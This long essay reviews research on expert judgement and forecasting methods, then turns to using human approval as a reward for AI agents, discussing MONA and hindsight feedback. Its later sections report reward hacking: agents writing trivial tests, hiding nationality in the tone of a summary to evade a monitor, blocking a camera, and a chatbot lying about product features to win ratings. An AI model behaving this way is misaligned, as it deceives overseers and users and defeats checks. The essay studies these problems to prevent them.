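Researchers have long disagreed about whether experts are better mainly because they recognise familiar patterns or because they look further ahead. If good judgement comes mainly from recognising patterns, an overseer needs experience with similar cases, and extra time to think won't help her much with an unfamiliar one. If it comes mainly from looking ahead, extra time should help even with unfamiliar cases.

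Holding (1992), in *Theories of chess skill*, concluded that chess skill relies on thinking ahead rather than on pattern recognition. In one of his experiments, players saw random arrangements of pieces, which contain few familiar patterns. Stronger players remembered them no better than weaker players did, but were better at finding the best move.

Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that this memory test covered only the starting position. They argued that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine, and that these patterns suggest which moves to consider next. In their view, strong players on average search only slightly deeper than weak ones.

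Gobet and Simon reported in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) that a top grandmaster played only slightly below his usual strength against about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He had little time to look ahead, so he must have relied heavily on recognition. This is good evidence that one exceptional player could do without long calculation, but weaker evidence about other players. According to PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* (2026), a study found that novices also rely more on familiar patterns than on calculating ahead.

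Familiar patterns can also mislead players. Gobet and Simon cite experiments by Pertti Saariluoma in which players tended to choose a longer, familiar route to checkmate over a shorter, unusual one. Both routes won, but the same habit could make an expert overlook an unusual danger.

### Measuring how deeply people plan

A player who looks one move ahead can choose the same move as a player who looks six ahead, so it is hard to infer search depth from a game. The blog post *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) describes a statistical model with one number for how well a player notices small differences between moves and another for how well the player avoids large errors. Adding a number for depth of thinking proved "tricky".

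*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game still has about 12 million billion possible positions. The paper's model gives each position a quick score based on features such as three pieces in a row, then explores the most promising continuations. To imitate human mistakes, it randomly leaves out some features and adds noise to its scores.

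Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each person's moves and measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play that the fitted model found. The fitted model also predicted, to some extent, how long people took and where they looked, which suggests that it captures something about how they think.

Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total, and their ratings rose by about 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The participants' quick evaluations didn't improve. In the first session, these evaluations had a correlation of about 0.53 with the true values, so they accounted for about 28% of the variance in those values.

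Planning depth also increased among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on a mobile app. Their quick evaluations started out worse than the laboratory participants' and did improve with practice.

Most people's estimated planning depth was between four and six moves, more than participants reported and more than earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that people don't plan all of these moves equally concretely. In their model, noise accumulates along each line of play. If every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total after four steps has a standard deviation of 2. The estimated depth falls when the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change, so the increase in depth with practice is more certain than the number of moves.

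In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned more deeply but played no better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more features, which cancelled out the benefit, though it is unclear why extra time would make people less attentive.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, describe the board game studied by van Opheusden and colleagues as relatively simple. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess and Go, where many important features aren't obvious to a beginner. Their results don't rule out pattern recognition in their own game, because the better players also remembered the relevant features of a position better. This may have let them evaluate positions faster and so look further ahead.

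### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than professionals would normally play in such a position. One of the two English-language commentators, a top-ranked professional, called it a very strange move, and the other thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

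Training AlphaGo on the commentators' first reactions would have taught it to avoid such moves. But a single win doesn't prove that the move was good, since AlphaGo might have won without it. The case is famous because the experts were wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often experts are wrong. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and someone who distrusted every strange move it made would sometimes have been right.

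### What professionals learned from the programs

Lee said afterwards that the match had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tested whether professionals as a group changed how they played. They analysed 5.8 million decisions from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each decision, the Go program KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the move it rated best. The study scored a decision as better when the difference between the two estimates was smaller.

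Shin and colleagues found that the quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. They also identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in their records. These novel moves improved by about 1.1 percentage points in the chance of winning and other moves by 0.6, so novel moves went from 0.6 points worse than other moves to 0.1 points worse. A gain of 0.6 points per move is small, but it could add up to about 18 points over a player's first 30 moves.

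Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the improvement. The 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, as did the moves professionals made after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before.

There was no comparison group without access to strong programs, so other changes in professional Go could have contributed to the measured improvement. KataGo's evaluations may also be biased towards players who learned from similar programs. But KataGo plays much better than any professional, so most of the improvement is probably real.

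In the 66 years before AlphaGo, professional Go players learned the result of every game, but their opening moves hardly improved. A win doesn't show which of a player's hundred or more moves were good, but a strong program can evaluate each one. This may be why the programs helped, though the game records don't show how players used them.

People can also learn ideas they didn't discover themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned only by playing against itself. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. So the players' earlier failure to find the moves wasn't a fixed limit on what they could understand. But four grandmasters are a small and unusual sample, and solving a position chosen to illustrate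 an idea is easier than noticing during a game that the idea applies.

### How games differ from an overseer's work

A chess player can see everything that affects the result, but someone reviewing a database change may not know that a forgotten script exists. Chess players also agree on what counts as winning, whereas a reviewer may have to weigh a faster website against a small risk of losing data. Nobody can calculate the right answer to that without first deciding how much each is worth.

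Serious players spend thousands of hours on the same game, usually learn the result the same day, and can then check every move with an engine. The reviewer's feedback is slower and covers only the option she chose, so she has far fewer chances to improve, even if she is just as talented and careful.

Games are harder in one respect, because a chess opponent looks for the most damaging reply, while a database doesn't search for weaknesses in anyone's plan. A grandmaster's error rate therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on a reviewer's.

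## Trials of methods meant to improve foresight

Professional Go players improved once they had programs that could evaluate every move, but most planners and forecasters have nothing comparable. They have to rely on simpler methods, such as imagining failure in advance, splitting a question into parts or averaging several people's answers.

A method can make people less confident, or help them think of more risks, without making their predictions more accurate. Suppose a team gives its plan an 80% chance of success, then lowers this to 65% after using the method. The new estimate is more accurate if 60% of such plans succeed, but less accurate if 85% do. And if the method lowers the team's confidence in every plan by 15 points, the team is no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

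### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem takes place before work on a project starts. The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly, and each person writes down possible reasons alone. The team then collects the reasons one at a time, starting with the project manager's, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. For the column deletion, the reviewer would imagine that it is the end of the month and the billing run has failed, and ask why.

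In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) argues that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice their doubts during planning. In one of his examples, a previously silent member of a military project said during the premortem that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The premortem may have helped by getting him to share what he already knew, which is useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's foresight.

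The usual evidence for premortems is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but nobody assessed the quality of the reasons. Klein writes that prospective hindsight made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment didn't measure this.

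The claim has since changed further. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* presents the result as a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes, which would be low accuracy on many yes-or-no questions.

Later trials mostly measured confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu, each using one of five procedures. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so the trial can't show whether the fall in confidence or the later rise was justified.

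Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a plan for responding to a security breach at their university. Imagining that the plan had succeeded had no detectable effect on confidence compared with a filler task. In a second experiment with 43 students, people who did the premortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The paper left the effect on forecasts for later studies.

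*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a much larger set of experiments, whose 2,345 participants included people predicting basketball and fantasy football results and people setting health goals. Imagining failure reduced participants' confidence, but it also made them blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. It did not affect whether they took action to improve their results, such as by doing research or updating a prediction. A reviewer who blames the imagined billing failure on "unlucky timing" has no reason to search for the forgotten script.

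The trial closest to a test of foresight used a real case whose outcome the researchers knew. According to Collins, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were more likely to name the unexpected problems that had actually occurred.

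This is better evidence than a change in confidence, but a team that names more risks is more likely to include the right one by chance. A test of accuracy would require teams to give each risk a probability, so that false alarms counted against them. The comparison also included only about 20 teams, each with four to six people.

There is also a little evidence that premortems improve performance. Teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises they planned with a premortem than in those they planned with the standard military procedure. Planning and execution took no longer. But the exercises were short, so the result doesn't show that a premortem helps people foresee problems a year ahead.

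### Splitting a question into parts

Decomposition means estimating the parts of something and then combining them. It can reduce error because mistakes in different parts partly cancel.

Suppose a database migration has 16 parts that take 10 hours each, and an engineer's estimate for each part has a standard error of 4 hours. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is √16 × 4 = 16 hours, or 10% of the true total of 160. If she would otherwise estimate the whole migration with a standard error of 40 hours, estimating the parts separately reduces the standard error by 60%.

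But the errors may share a cause, such as a server that is slower than she thinks. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two parts, then

standard error of the total = 16 × √(1 + 15*r*)

The typical error reaches 40 hours, and the benefit disappears, if the correlation between her errors is 0.35, and it rises to 64 hours if the correlation is 1. If she also forgets four of the 16 parts, her estimate is 40 hours too low on average, and the typical error is about 42 hours even if her errors on the other parts are independent.

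Errors combine differently when the parts are multiplied. To estimate how many haircuts a city buys in a year, someone might multiply the population by the number of haircuts per person. If one figure is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the result is only 4% too low. If both are 20% too high, the result is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) use this 44% example in *Judgmental Decomposition* to show the danger of multiplying estimates. MacGregor's later chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

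To test the method, MacGregor and Armstrong randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating the parts and multiplying them. The table shows the typical error as a ratio, so 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true value.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
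| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

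Splitting estimates into parts helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, where people had little idea of the answer, but with only one of the four small quantities. For the large quantities, dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about four times. MacGregor and Armstrong overstate the improvement as roughly 20-fold because they subtracted the ratios instead.

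The question about Argentine immigrants shows why splitting can fail. People disagreed as much about each part as about the total, so multiplying their estimates of the parts compounded the errors. MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend splitting only when people are very unsure of the whole and can estimate the parts more accurately.

*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), a checklist of forecasting methods, reports that decomposition reduces error by 35% on average. That average is little help to someone whose question resembles the one about immigrants. MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment also used quantities that anyone could look up in an almanac, so it didn't test how well people predict the future.

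Listing a task's parts can lengthen people's time estimates even if they don't estimate each part separately. Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy a gift for gave longer estimates. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, summarises the research as showing that such "unpacking" minimises the planning fallacy.

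Unpacking a task into its parts doesn't always lengthen time estimates, and a longer estimate is an improvement only if the original was too short. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked 152 students how long it would take to format a document. Students whose instructions mentioned adding italics and boldface, which are quick jobs, gave shorter estimates than students whose instructions mentioned no parts. Students whose instructions mentioned inserting phonetic characters, a slower job, gave the longest estimates, but the difference between them and the group given no parts wasn't statistically significant.

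The position of the mentioned step also mattered. Students estimating how long they would take to get ready for a date after jogging gave longer estimates when the question mentioned an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, than when it mentioned a late one, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people think in more detail about whatever comes after the step they are reminded of. Someone presenting a plan for approval could therefore shift the reviewer's estimate by choosing which steps to mention, without saying anything false.

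Carney (2023) found that unpacking a task (listing its parts) raised estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning it came from chance rather than missing knowledge. Carney had not yet tested whether unpacking affected the error in predicting real completion times. When online workers unpacked a to-do list, the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks will take, didn't detectably shrink.

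Decomposition is likely to be least reliable in complex systems, where the main difficulty is identifying the parts. The Ericsson developers described earlier named only about a third of the classes they eventually changed, so even perfect time estimates for the classes they named could have missed most of the work.

### Correcting an estimate from past overruns

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a calculation. A planner chooses a group of similar past projects, compares their results with their estimates, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly.

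Suppose a company's last ten database migrations took 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.4 times as long as planned. An engineer estimates that the next one will take 100 hours. The median ratio is 1.35, so she should allow 135 hours if she wants an even chance of finishing in time. For an 80% chance, she should allow 180 hours, because eight of the ten migrations took no more than 1.8 times their estimate. A manager budgeting for many migrations should use the average ratio of 1.6, or 160 hours for each one estimated at 100.

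The estimate depends on which projects count as similar. If the five migrations with ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 used the same database software as the new one, their median gives an estimate of 110 hours. If the new migration is more like the other five, the estimate is 180 hours. The cases in a narrow class are more relevant, but there are fewer of them, and a planner who wants approval can choose the class that gives the lowest estimate. She can also submit a lower initial estimate if she knows that someone will multiply it.

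The correction mainly removes bias. Every project in the same class gets the same multiplier, so their ranking doesn't change. Similarly, in the experiment where students connected their past assignments to a new one, their predictions lost their optimistic bias but missed by as much as before.

Knowing about one's own bias may not be enough to correct it. When researchers asked 322 people about past projects, they reported finishing slightly later than they had predicted, on average, but this awareness didn't make them less optimistic about their current project. A fixed calculation has the advantage of working even if people remain optimistic.

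There is some direct evidence that reference class forecasting improves accuracy. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it with common project-management methods, using data from real projects, and found it the most accurate for both cost and duration. Forecasts of finished projects are weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance, because researchers may choose the reference class with some knowledge of how the projects went.

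The best evidence at longer horizons comes from forecasts of company profits, where statistical models similarly rely on past cases. The best of these models was much more accurate than stock analysts three years ahead. But past cases don't always beat detailed knowledge. Doctors predicted survival better than a model based on symptoms, and specialists on nuclear proliferation beat the base rate over 25 years. The past frequency is a good starting point, and how far to move from it depends on whether people with detailed knowledge have beaten it before.

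A new kind of system may also have no useful reference class. A company that has never let an AI agent manage its database can look up how often its engineers' changes failed, but it can't know whether the agent's changes will fail as often or in the same ways.

### Training, teams and averages

The Good Judgment Project tested training and teamwork by randomly assigning volunteers in its forecasting tournament to different conditions. Some received about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, including habits such as starting from a base rate. Some worked alone, and others worked in teams that could discuss the questions online.

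Both methods improved accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. Training improved scores by roughly 10%, a modest gain for little effort. These results are much stronger evidence than the superforecasters' record because the project assigned forecasters to the methods at random. It chose superforecasters for their accuracy and then put them in teams, so their results combine talent with teamwork.

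*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) examines why these methods worked. Its BIN model separates bias from information and noise. Information makes forecasts vary with what later happens, while noise makes them vary in ways unrelated to it.

A simplified version with ordinary numbers shows how the three affect accuracy. If forecasters give their information the right weight, then

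expected squared error = bias² + variance that the information doesn't explain + noise variance

Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 100, the forecaster's information explains 40 of it, her bias is 3 and her noise variance is 20. Her expected squared error is 9 + 60 + 20 = 89.

| Change | Calculation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 + 60 + 20 | 89 |
| Bias halved | 2.25 + 60 + 20 | 82.25 |
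| Noise variance halved | 9 + 60 + 10 | 79 |
| A quarter more information | 9 + 50 + 20 | 79 |

The BIN model applies the same distinction to probabilities and estimates bias, information and noise from many forecasts and their outcomes. Satopää and colleagues found that reducing noise contributed consistently to the gains from training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters. This is a little surprising for training, which was meant largely to correct biases.

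"Noise" in this model can include predictable mistakes as well as careless inconsistency. A forecaster who always overreacts to news about elections and always underreacts to news about wars may have no overall bias, and the model can count her mistakes as noise. Two forecasters trained to misread the news in the same way could agree perfectly and still be noisy in this sense, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't help.

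Averaging works best when people make different mistakes:

expected squared error of the average = bias² + shared noise + (individual noise ÷ number of people)

This leaves out the error that comes from missing information. De Silva and Thesmar estimate that earnings forecasts three years ahead have noise of 6.5 with one analyst and 3.2 with an unlimited number, which implies about 3.9 with five analysts and 3.5 with ten. The first few analysts therefore provide most of the benefit, even at that horizon. Otis found a similar pattern when averaging forecasts to choose between policies.

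The average of several forecasts can be too cautious when the forecasters have different information. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and five people each find an independent piece of evidence that alone would raise it to 70%. Their average forecast is 70%, but the combined evidence implies about 99%. If all five found the same piece of evidence, 70% would be correct. The Good Judgment Project often moved its averages closer to 0% or 100% for this reason, using past questions to decide how far to move them.

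The tournament's horizons were short, so the trials can't show whether an hour of training still helps with forecasts ten years ahead. Training that reduces noise could matter more at long horizons if noise grows with time, as it did among the analysts, but it can't supply information that doesn't exist yet.

### Advice from an AI model

A language model can search for base rates, suggest overlooked risks and criticise a forecaster's reasoning within seconds. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of help improves forecasts. They asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions and randomly assigned each person one of three AI assistants. One was instructed to give advice like a superforecaster, and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group's assistant was an older model that didn't offer predictions.

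People who used the assistant designed to give good advice were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group, and, oddly, so were those who used the one designed to give bad advice. The stronger model may have supplied useful facts along with its bad reasoning, or questioning its advice may have made people think harder. When Schoenegger and colleagues left out one question with unusual results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%, but they made this comparison after seeing the data.

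Six questions are too few to show which kinds of forecast benefit, and none tested foresight over several years. The assistants used a model from 2023, and current models may give much better advice. Comparing assisted people with unassisted ones also can't show whether the people contribute anything. That requires scoring the assistant's own forecasts on the same questions.

Advice from one model could also make averaging less useful. If ten forecasters each have a noise variance of 10 and their errors are independent, their average has a noise variance of 1. If they all consult the same assistant and half of each person's noise variance comes from its mistakes, the average's noise variance rises to 5.5, although no individual has become less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues checked whether assistance made people's forecasts less diverse and found no consistent evidence that it did.

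## Human foresight as the reward for each step of an AI agent

A wrong forecast often does little harm because people can ignore it. But when an overseer's predictions serve as the reward for each step, training makes the agent more likely to take actions the overseer overrates. Developers might accept this risk to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want.

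Farquhar and colleagues designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent reward hacks that take more than one step. For example, an agent might disable an alarm and later do something the alarm would have caught, where neither step would earn the high reward alone. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a chatbot flattering the user to get a good rating.

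### How MONA changes the objective

For each action, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

immediate reward + expected sum of later rewards

MONA maximises

immediate reward + foresight approval

Suppose an agent that maintains a database can either repair a fault or switch off the nightly check that reports it. Neither action brings an immediate reward. The agent is rewarded for each night without a reported fault, so switching off the check leads to later rewards of 5, while the repair leads to 3. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours switching off the check.

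Under MONA, those later rewards don't affect the choice. If the overseer expects the repair to be worth 3 and sees no use in switching off the check, she rates them 3 and 0, and training favours the repair. This works even if she doesn't realise that switching off the check is a trick, as long as the plan doesn't look promising to her.

The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, as long as the overseer can see how each step helps. But anything that raises her approval of the current action, including a misleading explanation, also raises the agent's reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves this incentive in place.

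They also prove that MONA produces an optimal agent if the approval equals the later reward the best possible agent would earn. If the approval equals what a human expert would earn by continuing the task, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume exact predictions and perfect training, so they don't show how well MONA works with an overseer who makes mistakes.

### Three test environments

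In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed those tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it often repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

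In the second environment, the agent summarised each loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor did not detect. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality.

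In the third, called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. The game ended if a camera detected this. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

In each environment, the ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards, and only the MONA agent's training ignored the effect of an action on later ones. This is good evidence that short-sighted training can prevent hacks that take several steps.

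These experiments are much weaker evidence about human foresight, because no person predicted anything in them. Fixed language models checked the tests and the loan summaries, and Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval in Camera Dropbox from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. In one loan experiment, they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality. The results hardly changed, so the approval evidently had little effect in that environment.

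### Making the approval worse

Farquhar and colleagues added random errors averaging zero to the approval in Camera Dropbox to imitate an overseer with imperfect foresight. The agent behaved as intended more consistently when the approval was more accurate. They could still find a training set-up that gave good performance without reward hacking even when the errors were large.

That set-up required the agent to look further ahead. Each move in this environment carries a penalty of 0.01, so a move towards the goal is usually worth only about 0.02 more than a move away from it. In one test, the errors in approval had a standard deviation of 0.9, which is so large that approval can hardly guide individual moves. The agent then has to look far enough ahead to find the real reward for the box. It therefore probably did well with noisy approval partly because it relied less on the approval.

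Very noisy approval led to more reward hacking than no approval, perhaps because random errors made some moves towards blocking the camera look attractive. But without approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to solve the task.

Human errors are often less benign than these, because different people tend to make the same mistakes in the same direction. Suppose an overseer consistently thinks that pushing a box in front of the camera tidies up the grid. An agent trained on her approval would learn to block the camera even under short-sighted training, because she would approve each push.

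*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal approval with simple statistical models trained on examples to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. The best agent trained this way showed no reward hacking, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the agent with ideal approval.

This doesn't show that imperfect approval is safe, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could produce a more useful agent or bring the hacking back. Heath left tests of overseers with correlated errors to future work.

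Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on a simulation of what would happen next. In the loan environment, a separate, unchanging language model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the agent's approval. The agent soon learned again to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Training was still short-sighted, but the approval now included the later reward that MONA is meant to exclude. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real or simulated results.

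### The case for hindsight feedback

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that an evaluator who has to predict the consequences of an assistant's advice bases her prediction partly on what the assistant told her, so training rewards the assistant for making her optimistic. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows her a simulated outcome before she gives her rating.

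They tested it with a shopping chatbot. A shopper wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications of the three available models. Buying a product without the feature has a utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. Buying the cheapest product with the feature has a utility of 1, and buying a more expensive one with the feature has a lower utility.

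During training, a language model played the shopper and rated the chatbot, either right after the conversation or after learning whether the product had the feature. Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated shoppers' satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated shoppers' utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
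| People's immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People's utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People's regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The simulated shoppers and the people used different language models, trained with different algorithms, so their rows aren't directly comparable. But in both cases, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings satisfied shoppers by claiming that products had features they lacked. People liked both chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought.

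The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own small model instead of a much larger one, shoppers' utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

A simulation helps only with the consequences it covers, so a simulation of the next few hours would miss a billing run that fails in three weeks. Liang and colleagues show mathematically that the maximum error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer. If rewards vary by at most 1 per step and each step counts 90% as much as the one before, then by their formula the omitted steps can change a comparison by at most 3.1 after ten simulated steps and 0.05 after fifty. If each step counts 99% as much, the limit after fifty steps is still 60.

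### What the disagreement depends on

Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery and false claims are single-step hacks, and that hindsight feedback makes multi-step hacks more likely, as in their loan experiment. They would keep foresight approval and address single-step hacks with other methods, such as tools that help people evaluate an AI system's work.

Liang and colleagues don't discuss MONA, but their argument applies to it, because a MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Their theory also suggests a fix for the problem in the loan experiment, where the simulated loan officer read the agent's own summary. They want the simulated outcome to be independent of the AI system's statements.

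This answer is incomplete, because the simulated shopper also decides what to buy after hearing from the chatbot. Only the facts about the product are independent of the conversation. The difference in how the two experiments measured success is more important. The shopping utility measured what the shopper wanted, while the loan reward favoured decisions the researchers considered unfair. Hindsight feedback is most useful when the measured outcome is close to what people want, and foresight approval is safer when an agent could exploit the measure.

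The shopping experiment also provides little evidence about predicting the distant future. The television lacked 8K resolution before the conversation began, so an evaluator with the specifications could have caught the lie immediately. An overseer should therefore check an agent's claims against the files and logs rather than rely on its explanation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely.

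### How noise affects the choice between two actions

If training compares two actions, the overseer only has to rank them correctly. Suppose their true values differ by 1, and her rating of each has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of *s*. The noise in the difference between the ratings has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, so

chance of ranking them correctly = Φ(1 ÷ (√2 × *s*))

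where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With *s* = 1, she ranks the actions correctly 76% of the time. With *s* = 3, this falls to 59%, not much better than tossing a coin.

The variance of the noise in analysts' earnings forecasts was about five times as large three years ahead as one year ahead. If the noise in an overseer's judgments grew in the same proportion, her accuracy would fall from 76% to 62%, even if her bias did not grow.

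Averaging nine independent raters divides the standard deviation of the noise by three, which raises 59% back to 76%. The benefit is much smaller if raters share part of their error. In the table, each rater has a noise level of 3. In the third column, all raters share half of the noise variance. In the last column, their noise is independent, but they all overrate the worse action by 2.

| Raters | Independent noise | Half the noise shared | All overrate the worse action by 2 |
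|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 41% |
| 9 | 76% | 62% | 24% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 1% |

When raters tend to prefer the worse action, averaging their ratings makes the result more reliably wrong. A single rater sometimes chooses the better action by luck, but the average of a hundred raters almost never favors it.

Training on many similar cases works like averaging. If the overseer is right 59% of the time and compares the same two kinds of action 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, she favours the better one about 590 times. That is a clear signal, but it takes many comparisons to get. Random noise therefore mostly slows training. A bias that recurs in every comparison changes what the agent learns, and more training data can't correct it.

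### What people's labels on agent steps show

In several recent studies, people judged the individual steps of an agent's run. The largest set of quality labels, *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. The agents searched for information, used software tools or dealt with simulated customers. For each run, two annotators independently marked every step as helpful, neutral or harmful, and they agreed on 89.1% of steps.

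If the raters had given each rating as often as they did but at random, they would have agreed on about 53% of steps. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

These annotators needed much less foresight than an overseer who approves steps as they happen, because they worked from complete runs and had official solutions and labels from three language models. Fan and colleagues added this help because pilot studies on complex tasks had produced too much ambiguity and disagreement. Annotators agreed 89.1% of the time with both help and hindsight, and would probably agree less without either.

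A labelling rule also raised agreement between annotators. Once a step was wrong, they had to mark every step that depended on it as harmful until the agent corrected the mistake. Two annotators who agree about the first error will therefore usually agree about the steps that depend on it.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and try not to penalise later work for an early mistake. If an agent opens the wrong file but summarises it accurately, the summary is harmful under the first rule but could earn credit under the second. Developers have to choose a rule before they can judge whether an overseer's rating was accurate.

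Other studies also report high agreement, under favourable conditions. For *ClawTrack* (2026), three experienced professionals scored 50 steps on four aspects of quality, using detailed criteria written for each task, and reached a kappa of 0.87. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label, for failed runs by coding agents. But its two annotators started from the same draft by a language model, which may have increased their agreement.

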